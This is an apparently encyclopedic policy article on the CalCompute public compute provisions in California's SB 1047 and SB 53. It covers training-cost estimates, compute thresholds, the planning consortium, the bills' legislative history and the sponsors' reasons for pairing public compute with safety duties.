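# Public compute provisions in frontier AI safety legislation

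## Frontier AI safety laws, computing power and the worry about large firms

Public compute is computing power for AI that a public body owns, pays for or allocates, and offers to users who could not otherwise afford it. California lawmakers included public compute provisions in two bills whose main purpose was to make developers of the most powerful AI models guard against disasters. Senate Bill (SB) 1047 passed the legislature in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced both bills. Both call for a plan for a public cloud computing cluster named CalCompute, which nobody has built yet. The nearest federal counterpart is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives researchers and teachers access to computing, data and models.

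Training a leading AI model is so expensive that few firms can do it, and critics of safety rules fear that the rules will keep that group small. This is why a bill that regulates companies like OpenAI and Google might also promise computing power to universities.

### Why training a leading model costs so much

An AI model of the kind these bills cover is a very large set of numbers. In training, the developer adjusts these numbers little by little while running huge amounts of text and other data through the model. The size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (short for floating-point operations). Both California bills set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. This is a total, not a rate, although a legislative staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)*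 (2025), mistakenly gives it as operations "per second".

Developers do this arithmetic on GPUs, chips that carry out many operations at once. A large run needs tens of thousands of them, linked by fast networks in a data centre. Developers can buy the chips or use cloud computing, which means renting them by the hour from a company that runs the data centre.

The size of a run translates into money by a short formula, which Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use to estimate what AI companies pay:

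cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed of one GPU × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

For an Nvidia H800 chip, Denain and Wu assume a peak of about 10^15 operations per second and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. They assume that the chip reaches 15 to 35 percent of its peak speed, a share known as utilisation, in the main phase of training. At 25 percent utilisation and $2.00 per hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 112 million GPU-hours and costs roughly $225 million. To finish in about three months, the developer would have to run 50,000 chips continuously. Across the full ranges of utilisation and price, the cost varies from about $120 million to $560 million. Faster chips or less precise arithmetic lower the cost.

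That price covers only the final run. A developer first pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final runs of released models took about a tenth of it. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 23 and 12 percent respectively. A company that follows the leaders might skip some of the experiments, but three companies are too few to show how much that saves. Developers also have to pay for more than chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that hardware made up 47 to 67 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model, and research staff 29 to 49 percent.

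The sums have since grown. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. At the end of 2025 it was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, a common yardstick for computing power, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

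Both companies rent nearly all of this hardware from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a newcomer does not need to own a data centre. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so chips do exist outside the leading laboratories. But a newcomer needs hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably billions, before it has a product to sell.

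### What the two bills ask of developers

SB 1047 treated expensive training as a sign of danger. The full text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applies to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 FLOP to train and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A developer that adapted an existing covered model would also have come under the bill if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the FLOP thresholds, but the bill fixed the dollar amounts, adjusting them only for inflation. As computing got cheaper, the dollar test would have exempted developers who passed 10^26 FLOP but spent less than the dollar threshold.

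Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, as well as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes by a largely unsupervised model. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. It also had to report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance. If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or posed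 an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model ($22.5 million for a $225 million run), and 30 percent for later violations.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, had described it as focusing mainly on how developers build a model. Newsom (2024) made a similar complaint in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He objected that the bill ignored whether anyone used a system in a risky setting, and argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. The message does not mention CalCompute.

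On the day of the veto, Newsom asked three experts to help the state work out better rules: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). Their working group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose what they know about the risks of their models and outsiders get the means to check.

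Wiener built SB 53 on that report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP but replaces the training-cost test with one based on company revenue. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

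A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. With each new frontier model, the developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

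A smaller frontier developer has fewer duties. Its transparency report needs only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must still report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, and it may not punish employees in safety roles who report serious dangers. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation under the law's transparency and reporting rules, but only from large frontier developers.

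SB 53 is much milder than the bill Newsom vetoed. It does not require a shutdown capability or audits, create a board, or ban the release of dangerous models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

### The worry that safety rules favour large firms

Many opponents of SB 1047 argued that the bill would protect the companies it was meant to restrain. The newsletter From the New World predicted that it would "permanently entrench large AI companies over startups" by burdening developers with compliance work. Y Combinator, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, wrote an open letter against the bill that more than 140 technology companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

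The argument that safety laws give incumbents an advantage, called the entrenchment effect, rests on fixed costs. Writing a safety protocol, paying an auditor and keeping lawyers on hand cost roughly the same whatever the size of the company. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs $5 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a developer with $50 million in annual revenue, but 0.01% for one with $50 billion. The large firm hardly notices the expense, while the small one may give up or never start.

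Another reason to expect SB 53 to favour large firms is that companies that already publish safety frameworks have done most of the work needed to comply, while a new rival would have to start from nothing. In a letter reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would formalise practices that Anthropic and other leading developers already followed. Anthropic argued instead that the law would create a level playing field among developers who might otherwise cut back on safety to compete.

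Some critics went further and accused the large companies of wanting the rules. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, includes a statement that calls the bill "a play for regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated firms were bending the law to their own benefit. OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed SB 1047, as Astral Codex Ten, a blog that sided with the bill's supporters, pointed out, which makes the accusation less plausible. But a rule can entrench large firms even when they dislike it, as long as it hurts their smaller rivals more.

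Legislators responded to this worry mainly by setting thresholds. A company that never trains a model above 10^26 FLOP has no duties under SB 53's safety rules, and most startups are far below that level. While the Assembly was considering SB 53, members added a revenue threshold of $100 million, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained as a way "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". They later raised it to $500 million.

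Three trade groups complained that small developers can also build dangerous models, and they pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Bommasani and colleagues had made the same point in the working group's report, which cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. A high threshold spares small firms but leaves some risky models under lighter rules or none. Lowering it covers more of the risk but brings back the worry about entrenching large firms.

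### Public compute as a remedy, and the money for it

CalCompute is another response to the worry that safety rules favor large firms. In SB 1047's opening findings, the legislature gave the state a role in making compute accessible to "academic researchers and startups, in addition to large companies". The reasoning is that if safety rules burden small developers, the state can offset the burden by providing computing power, their largest expense. Public compute would lower that expense but not the much smaller cost of compliance. Whether it helps the firms that the rules might hurt depends on who gets access and how much computing they receive.

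Putting public compute and safety duties in one bill raises three questions: why the sponsors combined them when each could have stood alone, who pays for the computers, and whether a public cluster can offset an advantage that safety rules give to large firms.

A legislature can pass a law that creates a programme, names its members and sets its deadlines without giving it any money. The authority to spend comes from a separate grant called an appropriation, usually made in the annual budget. Until the legislature makes one, the programme is established in law but not in operation.

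SB 53's CalCompute section takes effect "only upon an appropriation in a budget act, or other measure", and according to the summary at the head of the law, the bill itself appropriates nothing. The safety duties bind developers whether or not the state funds CalCompute, because the companies bear most of the cost of complying. The California Governor's Office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), lists CalCompute alongside the transparency and whistleblower rules, with no mention that it still needed money to begin.

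## What the CalCompute clauses in SB 1047 and SB 53 require

SB 53 covers CalCompute in a single section, now section 11546.8 of California's Government Code. The section establishes a 14-member consortium to develop "a framework for the creation of a public cloud computing cluster", and dissolves the consortium once the framework reaches the legislature. It does not establish the cluster itself. It states a preference for housing the cluster at the University of California but does not require it, and it does not mention startups. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, overstates the section when it says that SB 53 "establishes a public cloud compute cluster" at the university for startups and researchers.

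### From appropriation to report

Under the section's opening words, the consortium is "hereby established". But until the legislature makes the required appropriation, nobody can appoint members, and the Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which houses the consortium, does not have to send the legislature a report. The UC CalCompute Coalition, a self-organised group that campaigns for the funding, reads the law the same way.

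The section sets no minimum appropriation. Since its purposes are a framework and a report, enough money to cover the consortium's expenses would probably start the process. A private gift would not start it, because only the legislature can make an appropriation.

Once there is money, officials fill the 14 seats as follows:

- The Secretary of Government Operations, who heads GovOps, appoints four representatives of the University of California, other public and private research institutions, and national laboratories.
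- The Secretary also appoints four experts in technology and AI, who provide technical assistance.
- The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three representatives of "impacted workforce labor organizations".
- The Senate Rules Committee appoints three representatives of stakeholder groups, such as ethicists and consumer rights advocates.

The Secretary chooses eight of the 14 members. The section has no voting rule, but if the consortium decides by simple majority, the Secretary's appointees could adopt a framework without any other member's vote.

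The three labour seats guarantee unions representation, although the statute does not define "impacted workforce". The phrase could cover the technicians who would run the cluster, workers whose jobs AI is changing, or both. Startups and AI companies have no reserved seats. A startup founder could serve as one of the technology experts, but so could an employee of a large cloud company. Under the text in AGORA, SB 1047 barred members of its Board of Frontier Models from having a financial interest in a company that the board regulated. Neither bill's CalCompute section has a similar rule, though the state's general conflict-of-interest laws might still apply. Members of the SB 53 consortium are unpaid, but the state reimburses their expenses.

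The consortium's framework has to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". At a minimum it must do this by fostering research and innovation that benefits the public, and by "expanding access to computational resources". GovOps then sends the framework to the legislature in a report, which must contain seven elements:

1. a survey of the public, private and nonprofit cloud computing platforms that California already has
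2. an analysis of what it would cost the state to build and maintain CalCompute, with recommendations on where the money could come from
3. recommendations on how to govern and operate the cluster
4. recommendations on the terms of use, including a process for deciding which users and projects to support
5. an analysis of the state's technology workforce, with recommendations for strengthening it and for CalCompute's part in that
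6. a detailed description of any proposed partnerships, contracts or licences with companies and other nongovernmental bodies
7. recommendations on how CalCompute can give priority to the existing public sector workforce

The report is due by 1 January 2027, regardless of when funding arrives, and the consortium dissolves when GovOps submits it. CalCompute has had no state money so far. If an appropriation comes after the deadline, the report will already be overdue when the members take their seats. The section has no substitute date, so the legislature would probably want to set a new one when it provides the money.

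A nonprofit that also calls itself CalCompute is preparing a framework report, which it describes as due to the legislature. The nonprofit is not a government agency and has no role under section 11546.8. Its report could inform legislators, but it would not fulfil the duty that the statute places on GovOps and the consortium.

### Owned machines, staff and a university home

The consortium must design the CalCompute cluster to include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", people to operate and maintain it, and people to train and support its users.

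"Fully owned and hosted" most naturally means that a public body would buy the machines and run them itself, although the text does not name the owner. A programme that widened access only by handing out compute credits, which are prepaid allowances on a company's cloud, would not meet the ownership requirement. The consortium could still propose credits as a supplement, because the statute allows CalCompute to include more than the listed items.

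The sixth element of the report reinforces this requirement. If the consortium proposes a partnership with a technology company, it has to show in the report that the deal is consistent with public ownership and with the preference for the University of California. The consortium could suggest buying chips from Nvidia or hiring a contractor to install them, but it would have much more trouble justifying a plan for the state to rent time on a cluster owned by Amazon or Microsoft. Arrangements in between are harder to judge. For example, it is unclear whether the platform would count as fully "hosted" if the university owned the machines but kept them in a commercial data centre.

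Ownership gives a public body control over who uses the machines and at what price, and no cloud provider can raise the rent or withdraw the service. But the state has to pay for chips, networking and space before anyone can use them, and it bears the loss when newer chips make the old ones poor value. Renting 1,000 GPUs around the clock for a year at $2.00 per GPU-hour costs about $17.5 million, and the state can stop at the end of the contract.

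The two staffing requirements matter because many of the people who lack machines could do little with the machines alone. Staff have to replace failed parts and schedule the work, and a research group that has only used a few chips needs help to spread a job across hundreds. Staff salaries recur every year, so a cost analysis has to include them along with the hardware.

The preference for the University of California is weaker than the ownership requirement. The consortium must make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that CalCompute is established within the university "to the extent possible". The section does not oblige the university to accept the cluster or contribute to its cost. If the university declined, the consortium could propose another host.

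If the university hosts the cluster, the university may receive private donations for it. This permission does not extend to any other host. The section does not limit the size of donations or restrict who may give, so a frontier developer or a chip manufacturer could help pay for a cluster whose stated aims include wider access to computing.

### What the statute leaves open

Section 11546.8 does not specify the cluster's size in chips, FLOP or dollars. A cluster of 100 GPUs or 100,000 could satisfy it, as long as a public body owned and staffed the cluster. The consortium would have to propose a scale and estimate the cost, and the legislature could then accept the proposal, reduce it or ignore it.

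The statute also leaves the consortium to recommend who could use the cluster. A cluster open only to universities would do little directly for a small company that competes with Google. SB 53's findings omit SB 1047's sentence about access for researchers and startups, and do not discuss computing power. The only guidance is the general aim of "equitable innovation" through wider access. A framework that admitted startups would fit that aim, but so might one that served only professors and students. The section does not specify whether users would pay, or how the cluster should divide its time between large and small projects.

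Most importantly, the clauses do not require anyone to build CalCompute. The California Legislature wrote that CalCompute "shall include" a platform and staff, which specifies what the cluster must contain if it is built. It did not order an agency to buy a cluster or set a date for opening one. After the consortium dissolves, no body is responsible for carrying out the framework. The legislature would have to approve spending at least twice, first on the plan and then on the machines, and it would probably need to pass another law saying who is in charge of the machines.

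### How the clause changed from 2024 to 2025

The first version looked more ambitious. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), SB 1047 as Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, directed the state's Department of Technology to commission consultants "to create" CalCompute. The cluster was to focus primarily on research into the safe and secure deployment of large AI models, and on "equitable innovation". In SB 53, safety appears only as one of four adjectives describing the AI that the cluster should advance.

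The consultants would also have begun with a plan. They would have had to consider the scope of the cluster, possible partnerships, rules for choosing projects, and the effect on the public workforce. They would also have had to address how to limit harm from projects that used the cluster and what computing power California could use in a security, health or natural disaster emergency, two matters that later versions omit. The department would have reported to the legislature every year on their progress. This version, too, depended on an appropriation.

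The consortium replaced the consultants late in the session. An Assembly committee voted 11 to 3 on 15 August 2024 to pass SB 1047 with amendments, and the Assembly amended the text on 19 and 22 August, according to the bill history at FastDemocracy. The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), which compares versions of the bill, includes the text of 22 August. That text already includes the consortium and does not mention the consultants, even in struck-out words, so the change was probably made on 19 August. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 30 to 9.

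After the veto, Wiener carried the clause over into SB 53 almost word for word, before most of the bill's safety duties were added. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) preserves the bill as it stood after its first rewrite in February 2025. That version contained only the CalCompute consortium and protection for employees who report dangers at AI developers. It did not require safety frameworks, transparency reports or incident reports. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the final Senate analysis, attributes the duties to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports to Assembly amendments.

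| | SB 1047 as introduced, February 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53 in February 2025 | SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who plans CalCompute** | Consultants to the Department of Technology | Consortium in GovOps | Consortium in GovOps | Consortium in GovOps |
| **Their task** | "To create" the cluster, guided by a plan | Develop a framework | Develop a framework | Develop a framework |
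| **Membership** | No fixed number; must include national laboratories, public universities, and relevant associations or private stakeholders | 14 members from five categories, with no quota for any category | Same as SB 1047 as passed | 14 members: four from research institutions, four technical experts, three from labour, three from stakeholder groups |
| **Who appoints** | Department of Technology | Secretary of GovOps eight, Senate leader three, Speaker three | Same as SB 1047 as passed | Secretary eight, Senate Rules Committee three, Speaker three |
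| **Report** | Every year | Once, by 1 January 2026 | Once, by 1 January 2027 | Once, by 1 January 2027 |
| **Dissolution after the report** | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Preferred home** | None | University of California | University of California | University of California |
| **Private donations** | To the department, along with grants and local funds | To the university, if it hosts the cluster | To the university, if it hosts the cluster | To the university, if it hosts the cluster |
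| **Source of the appropriation** | Budget act | Budget act | Budget act "or other measure" | Budget act "or other measure" |
| **Safety duties in the same bill** | Yes | Yes | Whistleblower protection only | Yes |

All four versions contain the same requirement for a fully owned and hosted platform. They also all require an appropriation, although SB 53 made that condition slightly easier to meet. SB 1047 required the money to come in a budget act. SB 53 added the words "or other measure", so the legislature could also fund the consortium through a separate bill.

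The main change during SB 53's passage was to how seats are allocated. Earlier versions listed labour organisations among the categories from which members could come but guaranteed them no seats, and the Speaker and the Senate leader could fill their six seats from any category. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee shows an intermediate version that kept this arrangement but had members serve without pay. The enacted text gives each category a fixed number of seats, filled by a single appointing authority. The Speaker must now appoint three members from labour organisations. The enacted text also drops a fifth category, staff from other state departments and agencies.

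SB 53, the enacted version, also added a clause that dissolves the consortium as soon as the planning ends, so its members' knowledge will disperse unless the legislature creates a successor. Under SB 1047, the consortium could in principle have stayed in place after its report and advised the state while the state built the cluster.

### The competition safeguards that the legislature dropped

Like CalCompute, Section 22605 of the original SB 1047 bore on competition. It would have regulated the prices of computing power and AI models. A company operating a computing cluster would have had to publish a "transparent, uniform" price schedule for access to it, and could not have engaged in "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" when setting prices or deciding who got access. The same rules would have applied to a developer that sold access to a model covered by the bill.

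These rules addressed a problem for newcomers that rent chips from a competitor. Google, for example, rents computing power to other AI developers and also builds models that compete with theirs. Without a public price list, those developers cannot easily tell whether they are paying more than a favoured customer for the same service. A published rate would at least let them compare their offers against it and complain to the Attorney General, who could enforce the rules in court.

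The protection was limited because prices had to be uniform only "at a given level of quality and quantity". A provider could still have given large developers a volume discount, such as a lower rate for renting 50,000 chips than for renting 500, so long as it published both rates. The rules also would have applied only to very large clusters, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. That is roughly 100,000 H800 chips linked by fast networks, using Denain and Wu's assumed peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second for each chip. The rules would not have covered smaller cloud companies or a large company's smaller clusters.

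The pricing rules were still in the bill in the summer of 2024, when an amended version, the California Legislature's *CA SB1047*, added an exception. It let cluster operators give free, discounted or preferential access to public entities and academic institutions, or for noncommercial research. A cloud company could therefore have kept donating computing time to a university without breaking the uniform price rule, but the exception did not include startups.

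The pricing section was gone by 22 August, and the amendments that added the consortium most likely removed it. The bill that reached Newsom skips from section 22604 to section 22606. The texts contain no explanation for the deletion. Section 22604 remained, and it would have required cluster operators to check the identity and plans of customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. That was a safety rule and would not have helped small developers with prices.

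Later versions of the bill also dropped some weaker safeguards. The introduced bill created a Frontier Model Division within the Department of Technology, whose tasks included monitoring "the functioning of markets for artificial intelligence models". The summer version removed that task. The division would also have appointed an advisory committee on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may freely use and modify, to look into tax credits and other incentives for developers whose models fell outside the safety rules. The summer version kept the committee, but the final bill removed both the committee and the division. It kept one seat for the open-source community on the Board of Frontier Models. The original plan for CalCompute also called for an analysis of "dominant cloud providers", their relative computing power and their pricing. The later versions ask for a general survey of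 cloud platforms, which could cover market power but does not have to.

The pricing rules would have bound private companies without requiring the state to buy any chips. The legislature kept CalCompute, which cannot operate until the state funds it. SB 53 did not restore the pricing rules or impose any other duties on operators of computing clusters.

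## Why sponsors put public compute and safety duties in one bill

Scott Wiener said publicly that CalCompute would give researchers and startups computing power, help California's AI industry grow, and support research into AI safety. He explained less often why it belonged in the same bill as safety duties. One likely reason is that a bill offering something to startups, universities and unions can attract more supporters and is harder for opponents to call hostile to innovation. Wiener and the groups behind the bills did not give this reason in their statements at the time. The evidence for it is indirect and comes from who joined each coalition, when they joined and what they said they wanted.

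### Wiener's stated reasons

Senator Scott Wiener combined safety duties with CalCompute before he introduced SB 1047. In September 2023 he unveiled SB 294, an "intent bill" that outlined a proposal for comment before he wrote the full text. The outline included CalCompute, safety testing, liability for foreseeable harm, and identity checks on customers who rent enough computing to train a frontier model. His office, in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, traced the idea for CalCompute to a Stanford proposal for a National Research Cloud and described a cluster for researchers and smaller developers, housed in the state's public universities and "dedicated to research into the safe and secure development of large-scale AI systems". About six weeks later, President Biden signed an executive order that also combined safety reporting with public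 compute, through NAIRR.

One reason sponsors combined public compute with safety duties, according to the announcement, is that the cluster could help small businesses while guiding AI research towards safe practices. Whoever runs a public cluster decides which projects get time on it, so the state could favour careful work without ordering anyone to do it. The safety duties would cover the few companies that can afford their own computing.

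Senator Scott Wiener added an argument about trust when he launched SB 1047 in February 2024. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, says that people will widely adopt a new technology only if they trust that it is safe and suits their needs and values. The safety duties would help make AI safe, and CalCompute would help it suit people's needs and values by letting startups, researchers and community groups take part in developing it. The argument has a gap, because a community group with time on a public cluster could build or adapt its own model but would gain no influence over the models that OpenAI or Google sells to millions of people.

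After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener talked mostly about access and economic growth. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, described CalCompute as low-cost computing for researchers and startups. When he added the transparency duties to SB 53 in July 2025, Wiener said he was expanding the bill to increase transparency and to "advance an industrial policy for AI", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). An industrial policy is a government's effort to build up a chosen industry. At an Assembly hearing on the amended bill, he presented CalCompute as help for people who cannot afford computing as it gets more expensive, according to a CalMatters transcript.

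Wiener came closest to giving a political reason when he wrote, in both April and September 2025, that SB 53 would allow California "to demonstrate that safety does not stifle success". He offered the whole bill, including CalCompute, as an answer to the charge that safety rules hold back the industry.

Senator Scott Wiener did not present CalCompute as compensation for small companies that the rules might hurt. His office said in 2024 that SB 1047 created no new obligations for startups. In 2025, a coalition led by the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, wrote that the bill "would impose no burden on smaller companies", in a letter reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Offering CalCompute as compensation would have contradicted these claims. The idea that it offsets any advantage the rules give large incumbents is therefore an inference from the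 bills' contents.

### Safety research and the shortage of computing at universities

Legislative staff made a fuller case for the cluster than Wiener did. California's *Senate Judiciary Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) quotes a Washington Post article on the gap between companies and universities. Meta was planning to acquire 350,000 GPUs, while Stanford's Natural Language Processing Group had 68. In 2022, the technology industry produced 32 significant machine learning models, and academics produced three. The chip comparison is a little unfair because it sets a whole company against one research group, but even a hundred groups of that size would have had only about 2 percent of the chips Meta planned to acquire.

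The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued in its analyses that this shortage affects safety. Universities are normally the institutions that study whether a new technology is safe and effective, but without enough computing they cannot do research at the scale of the large developers, and they fall behind. The committee expected CalCompute to give them the means for research that would "inform and protect the public", and it described the cluster's purpose as supporting AI research and safety testing.

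Another reason to want public machines for this work is independence from technology companies. According to the Post article, scholars often get computing power by working with these companies, and researchers said this pushes their work towards commercial uses. Academics who depend on a company for chips might also hesitate to publish findings that embarrass it.

Public compute could also make SB 53's transparency duties more useful. Outside researchers with enough computing power could try to repeat some of the tests that large developers summarise in their reports. But SB 53 does not require developers to let outsiders examine their models, so researchers could test only models that developers had released or agreed to share.

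This makes safety research a good reason for pairing public compute with safety duties, but it became less prominent over time. In 2023, Wiener's office described a cluster "dedicated" to safety research, while the law Newsom signed in 2025 reserves no computing time for it. In April 2025, Wiener still promised the Senate Judiciary Committee that CalCompute would conduct research into the safe deployment of large models, although that was no longer the focus of the bill's text. His September statement described CalCompute only as a resource for startups and researchers who want to develop large AI systems.

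The Secure AI Project's coalition also didn't mention safety research when it argued for the cluster. It wrote that CalCompute would encourage beneficial uses of AI and support small startups. If safety research had been the main reason for the cluster, the AI safety group that led the letter would probably have mentioned it.

### What each co-sponsor wanted

In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsors are usually outside organisations that helped develop it and campaign for it. The sponsors of SB 1047 were Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice (now Encode) and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. For SB 53, the Secure AI Project replaced the Action Fund, and the other two remained sponsors.

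Economic Security California Action, part of a network that campaigns to spread economic power more widely, put the most emphasis on CalCompute. Its 2024 announcement of SB 1047, *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access*, describes the computing cluster before it mentions safety testing. Teri Olle, the group's director, complained that a handful of corporations dominated the AI market and that people with brilliant ideas could not get the computing power they needed.

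In *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025), Economic Security California Action called CalCompute a "public option", meaning a government service that people can choose over private ones, and said it would disrupt the control held by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. When Newsom signed the bill, an affiliated group, Economic Security Project, also predicted in *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) that CalCompute would "dilute this concentrated market". Both announcements treat CalCompute as something the bill creates, but the bill only calls for a plan.

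For this group, both halves of the bill served the same purpose. Safety duties make powerful companies answer to the public, and public compute gives people an alternative to those companies. The group's argument does not depend on the entrenchment effect, because the concentration it objected to existed before any safety law.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also linked concentration to safety, though not to CalCompute. It warned that if hospitals and banks all rely on a few frontier models, a flaw in one model could cause failures across a whole sector.

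The group's first announcement had also praised SB 1047 for requiring fair and transparent prices. The legislature dropped those pricing rules in August 2024, which left CalCompute as the main part of the bill that served the group's economic aims. Without CalCompute, the group would have had much less reason to campaign for the bill.

Encode, a youth-led organisation, talked mainly about safety. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, said at the launch of SB 1047 that the bill's guardrails would protect her generation and future ones from the risks of large AI systems. When the bill passed, Encode's Sunny Gandhi praised it for protecting the public from potential harms, in a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office. In July 2025 Encode AI (2025) welcomed the expansion of SB 53 under a headline about responsible development and transparency across the industry.

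The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published a widely signed statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Nathan Calvin, its senior policy counsel, said the state should help the industry avoid the most severe risks while making AI innovations accessible to academic researchers and startups. He said Wiener's bill accomplished both goals together, but did not explain how one helped the other.

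The Secure AI Project's coalition defended the transparency duties at length in its 2025 letter, then discussed CalCompute in a paragraph near the end. It quoted a supporting passage from the report of Newsom's working group for each of those duties but not for CalCompute, where it pointed out instead that New York was already setting up a similar cluster. The coalition still claimed that the bill implemented the working group's recommendations by combining light reporting rules with a public cluster.

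SB 53's co-sponsors emphasized different parts of the bill even when it contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protection. The passages the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted from their joint letter in April 2025 are all about whistleblowers. Economic Security California Action cared strongly about public compute, while the other co-sponsors supported it but gave it little attention.

### Unions, universities and other supporters

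Unions and the University of California had their own reasons to like the CalCompute clause. It included seats for labour on the consortium, and the university might host the cluster.

The list of 16 supporters that the Senate Judiciary Committee published in April 2025 did not include the University of California or any union. By 16 July the list had grown to about 40 names, including the university, the service employees' union SEIU California and a council of ironworkers' unions. The California Federation of Labor Unions had joined by September. The lists do not give the supporters' reasons.

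The timing suggests that Wiener may have agreed to labour seats in SB 53 to win the unions' support. The bill began to guarantee the seats at some point between late March and 8 July 2025, and the first unions joined the list of supporters between April and mid-July. But Wiener also added the transparency duties on 8 July, and unions that want more control over how companies use AI might have supported the bill for those. Unions had also backed SB 1047 before it contained a consortium. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* recorded support from technology companies and labour organisations in April 2024, when the bill still left the planning of CalCompute to consultants.

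The timing of the university's support is weaker evidence, because SB 53 had named it as the preferred home for the computing cluster since February, months before it appeared on the list of supporters. Most of the other supporters added between April and July were groups concerned with AI safety, children or the power of technology companies. They more likely supported the bill for its transparency duties than for its planned computing cluster.

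Academics and founders who endorsed SB 53 also said little about computing. In September 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's office collected statements from eight supporters in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. Three worked at Berkeley or Stanford, whose researchers might use the cluster, but all three talked about AI risks and the need for safeguards. The closest anyone came to mentioning computing was when the chief executive of Omidyar Network said that the bill "democratizes AI".

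A few people in the startup world welcomed the combination. Roy Bahat, head of the venture capital firm Bloomberg Beta, responded to SB 294 in 2023 by calling for more public money for research "along with appropriate limits on AI". Evan Conrad, founder of the San Francisco Compute Company, said in 2024 that he was excited to see support for academic research and startups in SB 1047. However, neither man had been campaigning against the bills.

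### How opponents responded

There is no public sign that any major opponent changed position because of CalCompute. The trade groups mostly ignored it.

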